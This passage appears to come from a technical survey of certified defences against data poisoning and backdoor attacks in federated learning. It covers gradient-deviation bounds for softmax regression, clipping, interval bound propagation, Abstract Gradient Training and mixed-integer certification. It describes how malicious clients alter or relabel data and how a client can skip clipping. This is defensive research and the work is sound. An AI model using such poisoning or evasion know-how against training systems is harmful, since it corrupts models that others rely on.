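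In the logistic example, the gradient changes cancel only partially. If five copies move by $(0,-0.5)$ and the other five by $(0,0.5)$, $B$ has length 0.010, less than a fifth of the bound. In a middle case, the gradient changes are perpendicular to one another. If they are also equal in length, the length of their sum grows with $\sqrt q$ instead of $q$, so for 100 altered examples it is a tenth of what the triangle inequality permits.

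Adding the same backdoor pattern to several examples tends to make their gradients change in similar directions. In a one-layer classifier, part of each example's gradient change is the distortion multiplied by the error on the altered input. When the examples share a pattern and a label, these parts are similar, so averaging does not remove them. Unrelated distortions of unrelated images have no such common part.

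### The constant for softmax regression

Softmax regression extends logistic regression to more than two classes. A matrix $W$, with one column per class, gives the scores $W^\top x$, and the softmax function turns them into a vector of probabilities $P$. The gradient is $x(P-Y)^\top$, where $Y$ is the label vector.

Xie and colleagues use the constant $L = \sqrt{2+2\rho+\rho^2}$, assuming that the weights have norm at most $\rho$ and the inputs have length at most 1. In their MNIST simulation, they cap the weight norm at $\rho = 3$ in the round when the clients attack, so $L \approx 4.12$.

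The constant $L = 4.12$ can be too small for longer inputs. For example, a uniformly grey image with all 784 pixels at 0.5 has length 14. If there are two classes and the two columns of $W$ are $a$ and $-a$, where $a$ is perpendicular to the image and has length $3/\sqrt2$, then $W$ has norm 3. Both scores are zero, so each class gets probability one half. A small distortion in the direction of $a$ then changes the gradient by about 21 times the distortion's length, which is about five times what $L$ allows.

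A constant that accounts for the length of the input is easy to derive. Write $\tilde P$ for the probabilities on the altered input and split the change in the gradient as

$$(x+\delta)(\tilde P - Y)^\top - x(P-Y)^\top = \delta(\tilde P - Y)^\top + x(\tilde P - P)^\top .$$

The norm of the part containing $\delta$ is $\|\delta\|\,\|\tilde P - Y\|$. Two probability vectors are never more than $\sqrt2$ apart, so this norm is at most $\sqrt2\,\|\delta\|$. The remaining part has norm $\|x\|\,\|\tilde P - P\|$, which depends on how quickly the softmax output can change with its input.

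Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the probabilities move by at most half as much as the scores. The derivative of the softmax at probabilities $s$ is the matrix with $s_i(1-s_i)$ on the diagonal and $-s_is_j$ elsewhere. The absolute values in row $i$ add up to $2s_i(1-s_i)$, which is at most one half. Because the matrix is symmetric, it can't stretch a vector's Euclidean length by a factor greater than the largest of these row sums. Many earlier analyses used the weaker constant 1, and one claimed 1/4. Nair shows that no constant below 1/2 works, because the probabilities can move by arbitrarily close to half as much as the scores when two classes share nearly all the probability equally.

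The scores move by $W^\top\delta$, whose length is at most $\rho\|\delta\|$. The probabilities therefore move by at most $\tfrac12\rho\|\delta\|$, and adding the two parts gives

$$L = \sqrt2 + \tfrac12\|x\|\rho .$$

Here $\|x\|$ is the length of the clean input, so the constant holds for an altered input of any length. If the model also trains a bias for each class, the bias acts like the weight on an extra input entry fixed at 1, so $\sqrt{\|x\|^2+1}$ replaces $\|x\|$. If only the network's last layer is trained, as in the sketch classifier, the same formula holds, but the features replace the pixels and the change in the features replaces $\delta$.

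At $\rho = 3$ and $\|x\| = 1$ this constant is 2.91, smaller than the 4.12 of Xie and colleagues. The two constants are equal at a length of about 1.8, so theirs is valid for inputs up to that length. An image with a tenth of its pixels white has a length of about 9 and requires $L = 14.9$. An all-white image has length 28 and requires $L = 43.4$. The size of distortion that Xie and colleagues can certify is proportional to $1/L$, so for images of length 9 it would shrink by a factor of 3.6 unless they rescaled each image to length 1.

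Neither constant covers false labels. The malicious clients in the experiments of Xie and colleagues add a pattern of size 0.1 and relabel the digit as 0, but the analysis counts only the pattern. Changing the class moves the gradient by $\sqrt2$ times the length of the input, so with both alterations

$$\|B\| \le \frac qn\Big(L\|\delta\| + \sqrt2\,\|x+\delta\|\Big),$$

where $\|x+\delta\|$ stands for the longest altered input. With $q/n = 0.05$, $L = 2.91$ and altered inputs of length at most 1, the pattern contributes 0.015 and the label 0.071. The false label accounts for more than four-fifths of the bound.

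### Bounds that do not depend on the size of the distortion

If no per-example gradient, clean or altered, is longer than $G$, then replacing one by another changes it by at most $2G$. The same cancellation and the same triangle inequality give

$$\|B\| \le 2G\,\frac qn .$$

The bound holds for false labels, replaced examples, swapped words and ReLU units that switch on, because it doesn't depend on how far the data moved. It requires a limit $G$ on gradient length. For softmax regression, $G$ is $\sqrt2$ times the length of the longest permitted input, so there is no such limit if a client can submit inputs of any length.

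The training protocol can also impose a limit by clipping. Under *per-example clipping* at a threshold $\kappa$, the client scales down each example's gradient to length $\kappa$ if it is longer, and only then takes the average. For the difference between the clipped average on altered data and the clipped average on clean data,

$$\|B\| \le 2\kappa\,\frac qn .$$

Clipping never increases the distance between two vectors. The bound $(q/n)L\|\delta\|$ therefore still holds after clipping, and the smaller of the two applies.

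The table compares the bounds for softmax regression on 28 by 28 images, with weights of norm 3, 5% of the examples altered, and $\kappa = 1$. It uses $L = 43.4$ and $G = 39.6$, which are valid for every image with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Distortion of each altered image | $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ | $(q/n)L\lVert\delta\rVert$ | $2G\,q/n$ | $2\kappa\,q/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel changed by 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.022 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
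| Every pixel brightened by 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| White 3 by 3 square on black | 3 | 6.5 | 3.96 | 0.10 |

The bound with $L$ is the smallest of the three only for distortions below about 0.046. From there to about 1.8, it is larger than the smallest bound but smaller than the bound with $G$, which matters if nobody clips the gradients. It is useless for the white square because it exceeds the largest gradient change that replacing the images could cause.

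The value $2G$ is itself a worst case, reached only when the clean and altered gradients both have the maximum length and point in opposite directions. When the label is unchanged and no pixel is negative, two softmax gradients are never more than 90 degrees apart, so $\sqrt2\,G$ can replace $2G$, which lowers 3.96 to 2.80. Late in training, when the clean gradients are close to zero, the difference can exceed $G$ only slightly, even with false labels.

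Clipping at 1 gives a much smaller bound here, but it also shortens the gradients of honest examples that the model gets wrong, and a clipped average is no longer the gradient of the training loss. A larger $\kappa$ harms training less but weakens the bound proportionally.

The bound also depends on the client clipping each example's gradient on its own device before averaging. A client that only alters its data will clip as instructed, so the bound holds for it, but a client that has modified its training software can skip the step. The server cannot always detect this from the length of the upload, because unclipped gradients may partly cancel and give an average shorter than $\kappa$. The server also cannot clip the individual gradients itself, because it receives only their average. Xie and colleagues clip at the server, partly because clients may be malicious, but they clip the parameters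 of the aggregated model rather than individual gradients.

A server can also clip each client's whole upload to a maximum length $C$. Two clipped uploads differ by at most $2C$, without the factor $q/n$. To match the per-example bound when a twentieth of the data is altered, the server would have to set $C$ to $\kappa/20$, which would also shorten honest clients' uploads.

### Why there is no matching lower bound

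An upper bound on $\|B\|$ leaves open whether a large distortion must have a large effect. Some work on privacy assumes that it must. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Probably Approximately Correct Federated Learning*, study a curious server that tries to reconstruct a client's inputs from the gradient it uploads. They assume positive constants $c_a$ and $c_b$ such that, for any two inputs with the same label,

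$$c_a\,\|\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;x_1,y) - \nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;x_2,y)\| \le \|x_1-x_2\| \le c_b\,\|\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;x_1,y) - \nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;x_2,y)\| .$$

This is a *bi-Lipschitz* condition. The left inequality is the earlier upper bound with $L = 1/c_a$. Under the right inequality, a distortion $\delta$ changes the gradient by at least $\|\delta\|/c_b$. In the privacy argument, this lower bound ensures that a guess whose gradient nearly matches a target gradient is close to the input that would produce the target. For a poisoning client, it would mean that every distortion changes its example's gradient by at least an amount proportional to the distortion's size.

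A small logistic model refutes this as a general claim. With $w = (1,2)$ and $y = 1$, the input $(1,0)$ has an error of $-0.269$ and a gradient of $(-0.269, 0)$. The input $(1.597, 0)$ has a higher score, so its error is only $-0.168$. This input is 1.597 times as long, and its error is smaller by the same factor, so the gradient is again $(-0.269, 0)$. A distortion of length 0.597 therefore leaves the gradient unchanged, so no finite $c_b$ exists.

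*R-GAP* (2020) calls such an input *twin data* and explains that it can arise in a logistic model because the gradient determines the product of the score and the error, and two different scores can have the same product. In one demonstration, a reconstruction algorithm that starts near the twin converges to it instead of the real image. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (2021) notes that twins exist even for large models with far more parameters than the image has pixels.

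Adding a bias to the logistic model removes this particular twin, because the bias's gradient is the error, which differs between the two inputs. Even then, the constant $c_b$ may be too large to be useful. For the confident model with $w = (8,2)$, a distortion of length 0.5 changed the gradient by only 0.0007, so $c_b$ would have to be about 700.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) still use the two-sided condition in *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, but restrict it to a local region of inputs. They say the condition does not hold for all neural networks and can fail when different inputs give the same gradient, including in networks with ReLU units.

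They also prove that a client can alter a batch without changing its update, even if the condition holds for each example. With $m$ examples of $p$ entries each, the client can vary $mp$ numbers, while the update has only $d$ entries, one for each parameter. If $d < mp$, some direction of change to the inputs leaves the update the same to first order. If the update also depends smoothly on the inputs and its derivative has constant rank nearby, as Zhang and colleagues assume, then some arbitrarily small distortions leave the update exactly the same, with all labels fixed.

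The sketch classifier trains 12,810 parameters, and a drawing has 784 pixels before enlargement, so 17 drawings are enough to satisfy $d < mp$, and the clients use batches of 128. The theorem does not apply directly to pixels at exactly 0 or 1, because they can move in only one direction, but it shows how much averaging allows the effects of distortions to cancel.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering the Interplay between Attack and Protection Complexity in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, state the condition for whole datasets as well as for single inputs. The dataset version fails for an averaged gradient in the mean-estimation example, where moving one input by $\delta$ and another by $-\delta$ changes the data but not the average. They acknowledge that the constants are hard to determine for real systems, but in this example no constant satisfies the condition, because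 the distance between the datasets is positive and the distance between the gradients is zero.

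## Computing gradient bounds for deep networks

The bound $(q/n)L\|\delta\|$ requires a constant $L$ that a ReLU network does not have. For a particular network and dataset, a computer can instead bound the gradient by replacing each number in its calculation with an interval that contains every value the number could take while the client stays within its budget. This gives a range for each coordinate of the gradient.

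### Passing intervals through a network

If each input entry $x_j$ can change by at most $\varepsilon$, it lies between $x_j-\varepsilon$ and $x_j+\varepsilon$. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their ends. These two rules give a range for every entry of $z = Wa$. Because the ReLU never decreases, applying it to both ends of an interval gives the range of its output. *Interval bound propagation* repeats these steps layer by layer to get a range for each of the network's scores.

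The backward pass follows the same rules. In a classifier, the output error is $P - Y$, and a class's probability reaches its upper bound when that class has its highest score and every other class has its lowest. The backward pass then multiplies the error range by the weights and the ReLU slopes. A unit's slope is 0 if its whole input interval is negative, 1 if it is all positive, and anywhere in $[0,1]$ if it contains zero. The range for a weight's gradient is the error range times the range of the layer's input.

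Treating the slope as uncertain gives a finite bound even across the jumps that ruled out a finite $L$. In Katende's single unit, with weight 1, bias $-1$ and label 1, suppose the input lies between 0.999 and 1.001. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output lies between $-1$ and $-0.999$, and the slope lies in $[0,1]$, so the bias gradient lies in $[-1, 0]$. The true gradient is either 0 or within 0.001 of $-1$, so the interval includes many values that never occur, but it contains the gradients on both sides of the jump.

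### Where the slack enters

In the earlier logistic example, with $w = (1,2)$, $y=1$ and a first input entry of 1, suppose the second entry $x_2$ can lie anywhere in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. The score $1 + 2x_2$ then lies in $[0, 2]$, the probability in $[0.5, 0.881]$ and the error in $[-0.5, -0.119]$. These ranges are exact, as is the range for the first gradient coordinate, which equals the error because the first input entry is 1.

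The second coordinate is the error times $x_2$, and the interval rule gives

$$[-0.5, -0.119] \times [-0.5, 0.5] = [-0.25, 0.25].$$

The true range is $[-0.060, 0.25]$. A value of $-0.25$ would require an error of $-0.5$ when $x_2 = 0.5$, but the error is $-0.5$ only when $x_2 = -0.5$. The multiplication rule treats the two factors as independent, although the same $x_2$ determines both.

Splitting the input range tightens the bounds. Computing them separately for $x_2$ in $[-0.5, 0]$ and in $[0, 0.5]$, then combining the results, gives $[-0.134, 0.25]$. But halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image would produce $2^{784}$ cases.

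The box still gives the exact size of the largest gradient change that a distortion in this range can cause. That change is 0.340, the distance from the clean gradient $(-0.269, 0)$ to the box's farthest corner. The Lipschitz bound for the same range, with $L = 1.125$, is looser, at 0.56.

In a network, slack also builds up between layers. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) gives a small example with two inputs, each in $[0,2]$. One hidden ReLU receives $x_1 + x_2$, another receives $x_1 - x_2$, and the output is the second unit minus the first. The interval bounds are $[0,4]$ for the first unit and $[0,2]$ for the second, which gives $[-4,2]$ for the output. The output can never exceed 0, because $x_1 - x_2$ is never larger than $x_1 + x_2$.

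*Linear bound propagation* recovers part of this lost information. Instead of two numbers, it keeps two linear functions of the input for each value in the network, one below the value and one above. When a ReLU's input $t$ can lie anywhere between a negative $l$ and a positive $u$, the line $u(t-l)/(u-l)$ lies above its output. For the second hidden unit this line is $(x_1 - x_2 + 2)/2$. The first unit's input is never negative, so that unit passes it on unchanged. The output is therefore at most

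$$\frac{x_1 - x_2 + 2}{2} - (x_1 + x_2) = 1 - \frac{x_1}{2} - \frac{3x_2}{2} \le 1 .$$

The upper limit falls from 2 to 1, halfway to the true value.

### Carrying a range from step to step

Sosnin and colleagues built these calculations into Abstract Gradient Training, a procedure for a whole training run. It keeps an interval for every parameter and updates all the intervals at each training step. Each interval starts as a single number, the parameter's initial value.

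At each step, the procedure first calculates two ranges for each example and gradient coordinate. The first range covers the case where the client leaves the example unaltered, so it reflects only the uncertainty about the parameters. The second also covers any change the client could make to the example within its budget. For the $i$th example and $j$th coordinate, the upper ends of these ranges are $h_{ij}$ and $\tilde h_{ij}$, respectively.

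The client can alter only $q$ of the $b$ examples in the batch. The procedure therefore takes the extra amounts $\tilde h_{ij} - h_{ij}$ and adds up only the $q$ largest. Coordinate $j$ of the averaged gradient is at most

$$\frac1b\Big[\sum_{i=1}^b h_{ij} + \big(\text{sum of the } q \text{ largest values of } \tilde h_{ij} - h_{ij}\big)\Big],$$

and the lower end follows in the same way. The new lower end of a parameter's interval is the old lower end minus the learning rate times the largest possible gradient. For the new upper end, the procedure uses the old upper end and the smallest possible gradient.

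For a batch of 100 copies of the logistic example, ten of them altered, this bounds the first coordinate of the average gradient within $[-0.292, -0.254]$ and the second within $[-0.025, 0.025]$. The true minimum of the second coordinate is $-0.006$.

The formula selects the $q$ worst examples separately for each coordinate. The image with the largest effect on the first coordinate may differ from the one with the largest effect on the second. Even if the client can alter only one image, the resulting box allows for both effects at once.

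If the client can replace examples with arbitrary data, training has to clip each example's gradient. Sosnin and colleagues truncate every entry of the gradient to $[-\kappa, \kappa]$ instead of scaling down the whole vector, because truncation works better with interval arithmetic. The guarantee therefore covers only training that truncates gradients this way.

After the last step, the final parameter intervals contain every model the client could have produced. To test a prediction, the procedure passes the test input through the network with these intervals as weights. If the lowest possible score of one class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no alteration within the budget could have changed the prediction. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that pass this check with the correct class.

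Linear bounds are harder to use when the weights are intervals, because the sign of a weight determines whether to use the upper or the lower line. When a combined weight could have either sign, Sosnin and colleagues use a plain interval for that unit instead. They found that linear bounds were tighter for deeper networks, while plain intervals were sometimes tighter for shallow, wide ones. Both kinds of bound are valid, so they compute both and keep the narrower range for each value. They use only intervals for the backward pass, because linear bounds on the loss gradient are too loose.

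### Why the ranges widen

With fixed weights, the width of the interval for $z_i$ is the sum over $j$ of $|W_{ij}|$ times the width of the interval for $a_j$. The absolute values prevent cancellation. If a layer has 100 inputs and every weight is $0.1$ or $-0.1$, its output intervals are ten times as wide as its input intervals. Two such layers widen them a hundredfold, apart from any narrowing by the ReLUs between them. Any one output of the first layer may vary across its whole interval, but the second layer's intervals are computed as if all the first layer's outputs could reach their worst-case values together, and usually no single input can make them do so.

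Intervals grow faster in wider networks because each neuron sums more terms. If each neuron has 400 inputs with weights of size 0.05, each layer makes the intervals 20 times wider. Sosnin and colleagues note that interval and linear bounds both tend to weaken exponentially with depth.

Longer training widens the ranges for a separate reason. In the logistic example with a learning rate of 1, the first weight lies in $[1.254, 1.292]$ after the step with ten altered copies, an interval of width 0.038. If the next batch contains only clean copies, a larger weight produces a smaller error and therefore rises less, so the possible values move closer together and the true width falls to 0.032. The interval update instead combines the largest weight with the largest rise and the smallest weight with the smallest rise, so the computed width grows to 0.045.

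Lorenz and colleagues identify this as a general defect. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so a parameter's range can never shrink, even if training is converging. They report that accumulated errors can make the parameter bounds explode in their earlier certifier, *FullCert* (2024), which also uses intervals.

The poisoning budget applies to each batch because the procedure carries forward only the parameter intervals, not a record of which examples the client has already altered. It therefore has to allow for $q$ altered examples again in every new batch. A client in the sketch experiment takes about ten steps per round, so a budget of five per batch allows for up to 50 altered sketches. The guarantee is valid for a client with five altered sketches in total, since all five could fall in one batch, but it is looser than necessary. When altered examples are spread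 randomly over the batches, Sosnin and colleagues suggest instead bounding the probability that any batch contains more than a given number of them.

### What the experiments certified

Sosnin and colleagues say that useful guarantees often need larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual, and the settings in their 2024 experiments reflect this. For the MNIST digits, they put all 60,000 images in one batch and trained for three passes, or three steps in total.

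The regression experiment trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, making one pass over about two million records of household electricity consumption in batches of 10,000. The bounds on test error were informative even when the adversary could distort every record in a batch. With 100 records altered by up to 0.01, the bounds were looser for wider and deeper networks and tighter for larger batches, where the same 100 records make up a smaller share. A higher learning rate made both the model and the bounds change faster.

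The bounds were also compared with the effect of an actual attack, which distorted 2,000 records per batch by up to 0.02 to push selected parameters as far as possible. The poisoned training runs stayed close to the clean one, while the computed bounds extended much further. Some of this gap may be due to a weak attack rather than loose bounds, so it does not measure the looseness exactly.

For a network with 128 hidden units on the half-moons dataset (two interlocking crescents of points in the plane), five flipped labels per batch loosened the gradient bounds about as much as 200 distorted inputs. The interval for a distorted input has a width that depends on $\varepsilon$, whereas the interval for a label that might be flipped covers everything from 0 to 1. In regression, where a label can also change by a small amount, distorted inputs loosen the bounds more than distorted labels for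 equal budgets, because the input interval passes through both the forward and the backward pass, while the label interval enters only the backward one.

The retinal experiment used a small convolutional network that classifies eye scans as normal or abnormal. Sosnin and colleagues first trained it without the rarest disease class, drusen, using a method that makes a network less sensitive to input distortions. They then trained only its dense part on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from the possibly poisoned drusen class. Distorting about 500 scans per batch by more than 0.02 was enough to bring the certified accuracy below the accuracy before this extra training. False labels alone had the same effect at about 600 scans, a fifth of the drusen scans in the batch. The number of scans needed was therefore similar for both attacks, whereas on half-moons one flipped label had loosened the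 bounds about as much as 40 distorted inputs. This is possibly because the interval for a distorted scan widens as it passes through the convolutional layers, while a false label does not affect those layers.

The backdoor guarantee was weak because the adversary could also distort scans at test time. A distortion of 0.009 lowered certified accuracy on those scans to below 50 per cent, even with no poisoned training data.

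Sosnin and colleagues describe the typical running time as less than twice that of ordinary training. Their timings per step vary more than that:

| Task | Ordinary training (seconds) | With bounds (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity | 0.12 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| MNIST digits | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Retinal scans | 0.10 | 0.96 | 9.6 |
| Steering a car | 42 | 53 | 1.3 |

Deep Partition Aggregation, a method by Levine and Feizi, gives guarantees against false labels. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. Each example is used to train only one model, so altering it can change at most one vote. On MNIST, Deep Partition Aggregation with 3,000 models gave stronger guarantees than Abstract Gradient Training at every number of flipped labels, but it took about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds.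 Because it uses an ensemble, it gives no information about the gradient of a single model trained in the ordinary way.

### Tighter bounds at a higher price

Exact methods keep the dependencies between values that interval arithmetic discards. They encode the training calculation as a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A 0-or-1 variable can record whether a ReLU is active or whether the client has altered an example. A solver then finds the largest and smallest values each parameter can reach.

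In their 2025 extension, Sosnin and colleagues compared this approach with intervals on 128 half-moons points, where the client could flip one label. The model had ten parameters and trained for 14 steps. The intervals had a total width of 339.7 and took 2.2 seconds to compute. An exact program for the whole run reduced the total width to 15.3 and took 54 minutes. The researchers also trained the model once for each label flip and confirmed that some flip reached each end of each exact interval.

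Solving each step exactly but keeping only an interval for each parameter between steps gave a total width of 198.5. More than half of the interval method's excess width therefore came from the information it discards between steps, including whether the client has already used its one flip. The program for the whole run has one 0-or-1 variable per example, so its budget applies to the dataset instead of to each batch.

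Lorenz and colleagues also solve one step at a time. Their method keeps the old weight and its gradient linked during the update, so a parameter's range can shrink, as it should have done in the logistic example. On a half-moons dataset with every input distorted by up to 0.01, they certified 81.4 per cent of test points, compared with 69.0 per cent for Abstract Gradient Training and 71.5 per cent for *FullCert*. At a distortion of 0.0001, all three methods certified between 83 and 84 per cent.

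The method solves two optimisation problems per parameter at every step, which would mean 25,620 problems per step for the sketch classifier's 12,810 parameters. Each problem also gets much harder as the batch size and distortion budget grow. In the first two steps of one test, the solver explored 4 branches with batches of 10 and a distortion budget of 0.01, but 174,552 with batches of 100 and a budget of 0.1.

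Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) also seek exact results in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. They put the training run and the test predictions into one program, so a full solution gives the worst possible attack and proof that none is worse. All their models had a single linear layer and were trained on at most 320 examples. With 100 points from the half-moons dataset and an hour of computing, they could prove the worst case only for fewer than six flipped labels. The earlier interval methods certified none of the test points in these experiments, so even the unfinished solutions were an improvement.

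Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, instead cover a wider range of attacks. Their attack budget can simultaneously limit the number of altered examples, the distortion of each input, the change to each label and the distortion of the test input. They average the predictions of models trained on random subsets of the data with random noise added, and calculate how far an alteration could shift that average. This avoids propagating bounds through the network, but, like partitioning, it certifies a prediction without bounding any one model's gradient.

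### Who could run the calculation

Existing guarantees for federated training use other methods. Xie and colleagues clip the global model and add noise to it. *SparseFed* (2021) derives a formula for a whole federated run, but starts from a Lipschitz constant for each coordinate. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) trains many global models on random subsets of the clients and takes a majority vote. It certified 88 per cent accuracy on MNIST with 20 malicious clients among 1,000. *FLCert* (2022) similarly trains one global model for each group of clients. Voting between models also protects against clients that forge their updates, since a malicious client can influence only the models it helps to train.

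Interval methods could in principle bound the gradient within one client's round. This is easier under FedSGD, where the client calculates a single gradient at the parameters $\theta_t$ it received, so the weights are known numbers and no interval width accumulates from earlier steps. Subtracting the clean average from the computed range gives a range for each coordinate of the gradient deviation $B$. Under FedAvg, the calculation has to carry parameter intervals through all the local steps.

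The server cannot do this calculation for a particular client because it does not have that client's examples. An honest client can do it, even if an outsider may already have altered some of its data. If the alterations are within the budget, the clean data are within the same budget of the data the client holds, so the range it computes around those data also contains the gradient it would have obtained from clean data. A malicious client could report a false range. An auditor with access to a hospital's original records could check the hospital's range, but no such auditor exists for millions of phones.

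The server could run the procedure on public data that resemble the clients' data. This would indicate how sensitive the current model is, but the guarantee would cover only the public dataset. The server could also use intervals wide enough to include every valid input and every label, which requires no client data. For softmax regression on images with pixels between 0 and 1, these intervals give bounds of $-1$ and $1$ on every coordinate of the gradient. For a deep network, the range would usually be much wider.

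## How the change grows over local training steps and reaches the global model

Under FedAvg, gradient deviations accumulate over the client's $\tau$ local steps. Each deviation changes the update directly and also shifts the parameters from which later steps start. The total effect is the *update deviation* $\Delta$, the model the client reaches on altered data minus the model it would reach on clean data, starting from the same $\theta_t$ and using the same batches in the same order.

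Let $\theta^s$ and $\tilde\theta^s$ be the clean and altered models after $s$ plain gradient steps, and let $g$ and $\tilde g$ be the averaged gradients on clean and altered data. Subtracting one update from the other gives

$$\tilde\theta^{s+1} - \theta^{s+1} = \Big[\big(\tilde\theta^s - \eta g(\tilde\theta^s)\big) - \big(\theta^s - \eta g(\theta^s)\big)\Big] - \eta\Big[\tilde g(\tilde\theta^s) - g(\tilde\theta^s)\Big].$$

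The last bracket is the gradient deviation $B$ at $\tilde\theta^s$. Let $B_{\max}$ be an upper limit on its length throughout the round, such as $(q/n)L\|\delta\|$. The first bracket compares two clean steps from different starting points. The shape of the loss determines whether these steps bring the two models closer or push them apart.

### Convex losses

A loss is convex in $\theta$ if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The losses of logistic and softmax regression are convex, but those of deep networks generally are not. If a convex loss has smoothness constant $\beta$, its gradients at any two points $u$ and $v$ satisfy

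$$\|g(u)-g(v)\|^2 \le \beta\,(u-v)\cdot\big(g(u)-g(v)\big).$$

Expanding the squared distance after one step from each point, and using this inequality, gives

$$\big\|(u-\eta g(u)) - (v-\eta g(v))\big\|^2 \le \|u-v\|^2 - \eta\Big(\frac2\beta-\eta\Big)\|g(u)-g(v)\|^2 .$$

If $\eta \le 2/\beta$, a clean step therefore never increases the distance between two models. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, use this fact to compare training runs on two datasets that differ in one example. Their aim was to explain why trained models perform well on new data, but the same argument works for poisoned data. Each step adds at most $\eta B_{\max}$ to the distance, so

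$$\|\Delta\| \le \tau\eta B_{\max}.$$

In the logistic example with ten distorted copies out of 100 and $\eta = 1$, the two models are 0.0340 apart after one step and 0.0612 apart after two. The gradient deviation at the altered model's new parameters has length 0.0298, so the distance after the second step can be at most $0.0340 + 0.0298 = 0.0638$.

Xie and colleagues prove a bound twice as large, $2\tau\eta B_{\max}$, and require $\eta \le 1/\beta$. In expanding the squared distance, they replace the square of a sum with twice the sum of the squares. If $D_s$ is the distance after $s$ steps, their recursion is

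$$D_{s+1}^2 \le D_s^2 + 2\eta B_{\max} D_s + 2\eta^2 B_{\max}^2 .$$

If the last 2 were a 1, the right side would be $(D_s + \eta B_{\max})^2$, which gives the smaller bound. Even with the 2, their recursion limits the distance after 30 steps to $31.7\,\eta B_{\max}$. The figure of $60\,\eta B_{\max}$ comes from an induction that only checks that $2s\eta B_{\max}$ is large enough at each step. The bound $\tau\eta B_{\max}$ can't be tightened in this way, because a loss that is linear in $\theta$ can attain it exactly.

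Some convex losses also pull the two models together. A loss is $\mu$-strongly convex if it curves upwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction, which adding weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) guarantees for a convex loss. As Hardt and colleagues show, a step with $\eta \le 1/\beta$ then shrinks the distance by a factor of at least $1-\eta\mu$. The deviations form a geometric series, and

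$$\|\Delta\| \le \frac{B_{\max}}{\mu}\big(1-(1-\eta\mu)^\tau\big) \le \frac{B_{\max}}{\mu},$$

however many steps the client takes.

### Non-convex losses

Without convexity, the smoothness constant still limits how quickly two models can separate. Their gradients differ by at most $\beta$ times their distance, so one clean step multiplies the distance by at most $1+\eta\beta$. Adding the new deviation at each step gives

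$$D_{s+1} \le (1+\eta\beta)D_s + \eta B_{\max}, \qquad \|\Delta\| \le B_{\max}\,\frac{(1+\eta\beta)^\tau-1}{\beta}.$$

The table lists the bounds on $\|\Delta\|$ as multiples of $B_{\max}$, for $\eta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 10$.

| Local steps $\tau$ | Strongly convex, $\mu=1$ | Convex | Non-convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 1.64 |
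| 100 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

The non-convex figures are very pessimistic. Two models separate at the full rate only if the loss curves downwards by $\beta$ along the line between them at every step. Upward curvature pulls them together if $\eta$ is small enough. If the loss in the example can curve upwards by 10 but downwards by at most 1, the growth factor per step is 1.01 instead of 1.1, and the bound after 30 steps falls from 1.64 to 0.35.

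For a non-convex loss, the bound also depends on when the altered examples are used. In the 30-step example, a deviation from the first step is multiplied by 15.9 by the end of the round, while one from the last step is not multiplied at all. For a convex loss, the bound is the same whichever batches contain the altered examples. Hardt and colleagues use the effect of timing in their non-convex proof. They compare two runs whose training sets differ in one of $n$ examples. Each step trains on a single example, so the runs usually stay identical for many steps before a deviation can start to grow.

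ReLU networks have no finite $\beta$, because their gradients jump when a change in the parameters switches a unit on or off. But if the client clips every per-example gradient to length $\kappa$, neither run can move further than $\tau\eta\kappa$, so $\|\Delta\| \le 2\tau\eta\kappa$. This bound no longer has the factor $q/n$, because the two runs have different parameters after the first step, so the gradients of untouched examples differ too. Without a smoothness constant, only clipping limits that difference.

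### The drift of honest clients

Honest clients' models also move apart during local training, because each client minimizes its own loss. This *client drift* is the difference between one client's model and either other clients' models or a centrally trained model, whereas the update deviation is the difference between two versions of the same client.

Suppose that two clients with equal weight estimate a mean using the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$, and that their data average 1 and $-1$. Starting from $\theta_t = 0$, with $\eta = 0.01$ and $\tau = 30$, their models reach 0.26 and $-0.26$. The average of the two models is still 0, the correct mean for the pooled data. If the first client adds 0.1 to a twentieth of its examples, its model reaches 0.2616 instead of 0.2603, a deviation of 0.0013. This deviation is 200 times smaller than the drift, but it still affects the average after the two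 clients' drifts cancel.

Drift cancels completely here because the two losses have the same curvature. *What's in a Smoothness Constant?* (Patel, Stich and colleagues, 2026) studies how drift slows FedAvg when curvatures differ. For convex losses, it proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the remaining error. These bounds depend on how much the clients' gradients disagree at the optimum and how much their curvatures differ. The paper also shows that the spread between local models depends only on disagreement along the average model's path, so clients may disagree strongly elsewhere without increasing the spread.

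Lucchetti and Völp (2026), in *CovFedAvg*, bound how far an honest client drifts from a centralised run. Their bound uses the same geometric sum as the non-convex bound above, but replaces $B_{\max}$ with a limit on the difference between the client's gradient and the global gradient.

### From one client's deviation to a certified prediction

The server multiplies each client's update by a weight $p = n_k/N$. In the round of the attack, the honest clients send the same updates with or without the altered data, so they don't contribute to the shift in the global model. If the altered data changes one malicious client's update by $\Delta$, the global model shifts by $p\|\Delta\|$, or by $\gamma p\|\Delta\|$ if the client also multiplies its update by $\gamma$. With several malicious clients, the total shift is at most the sum of their individual shifts.

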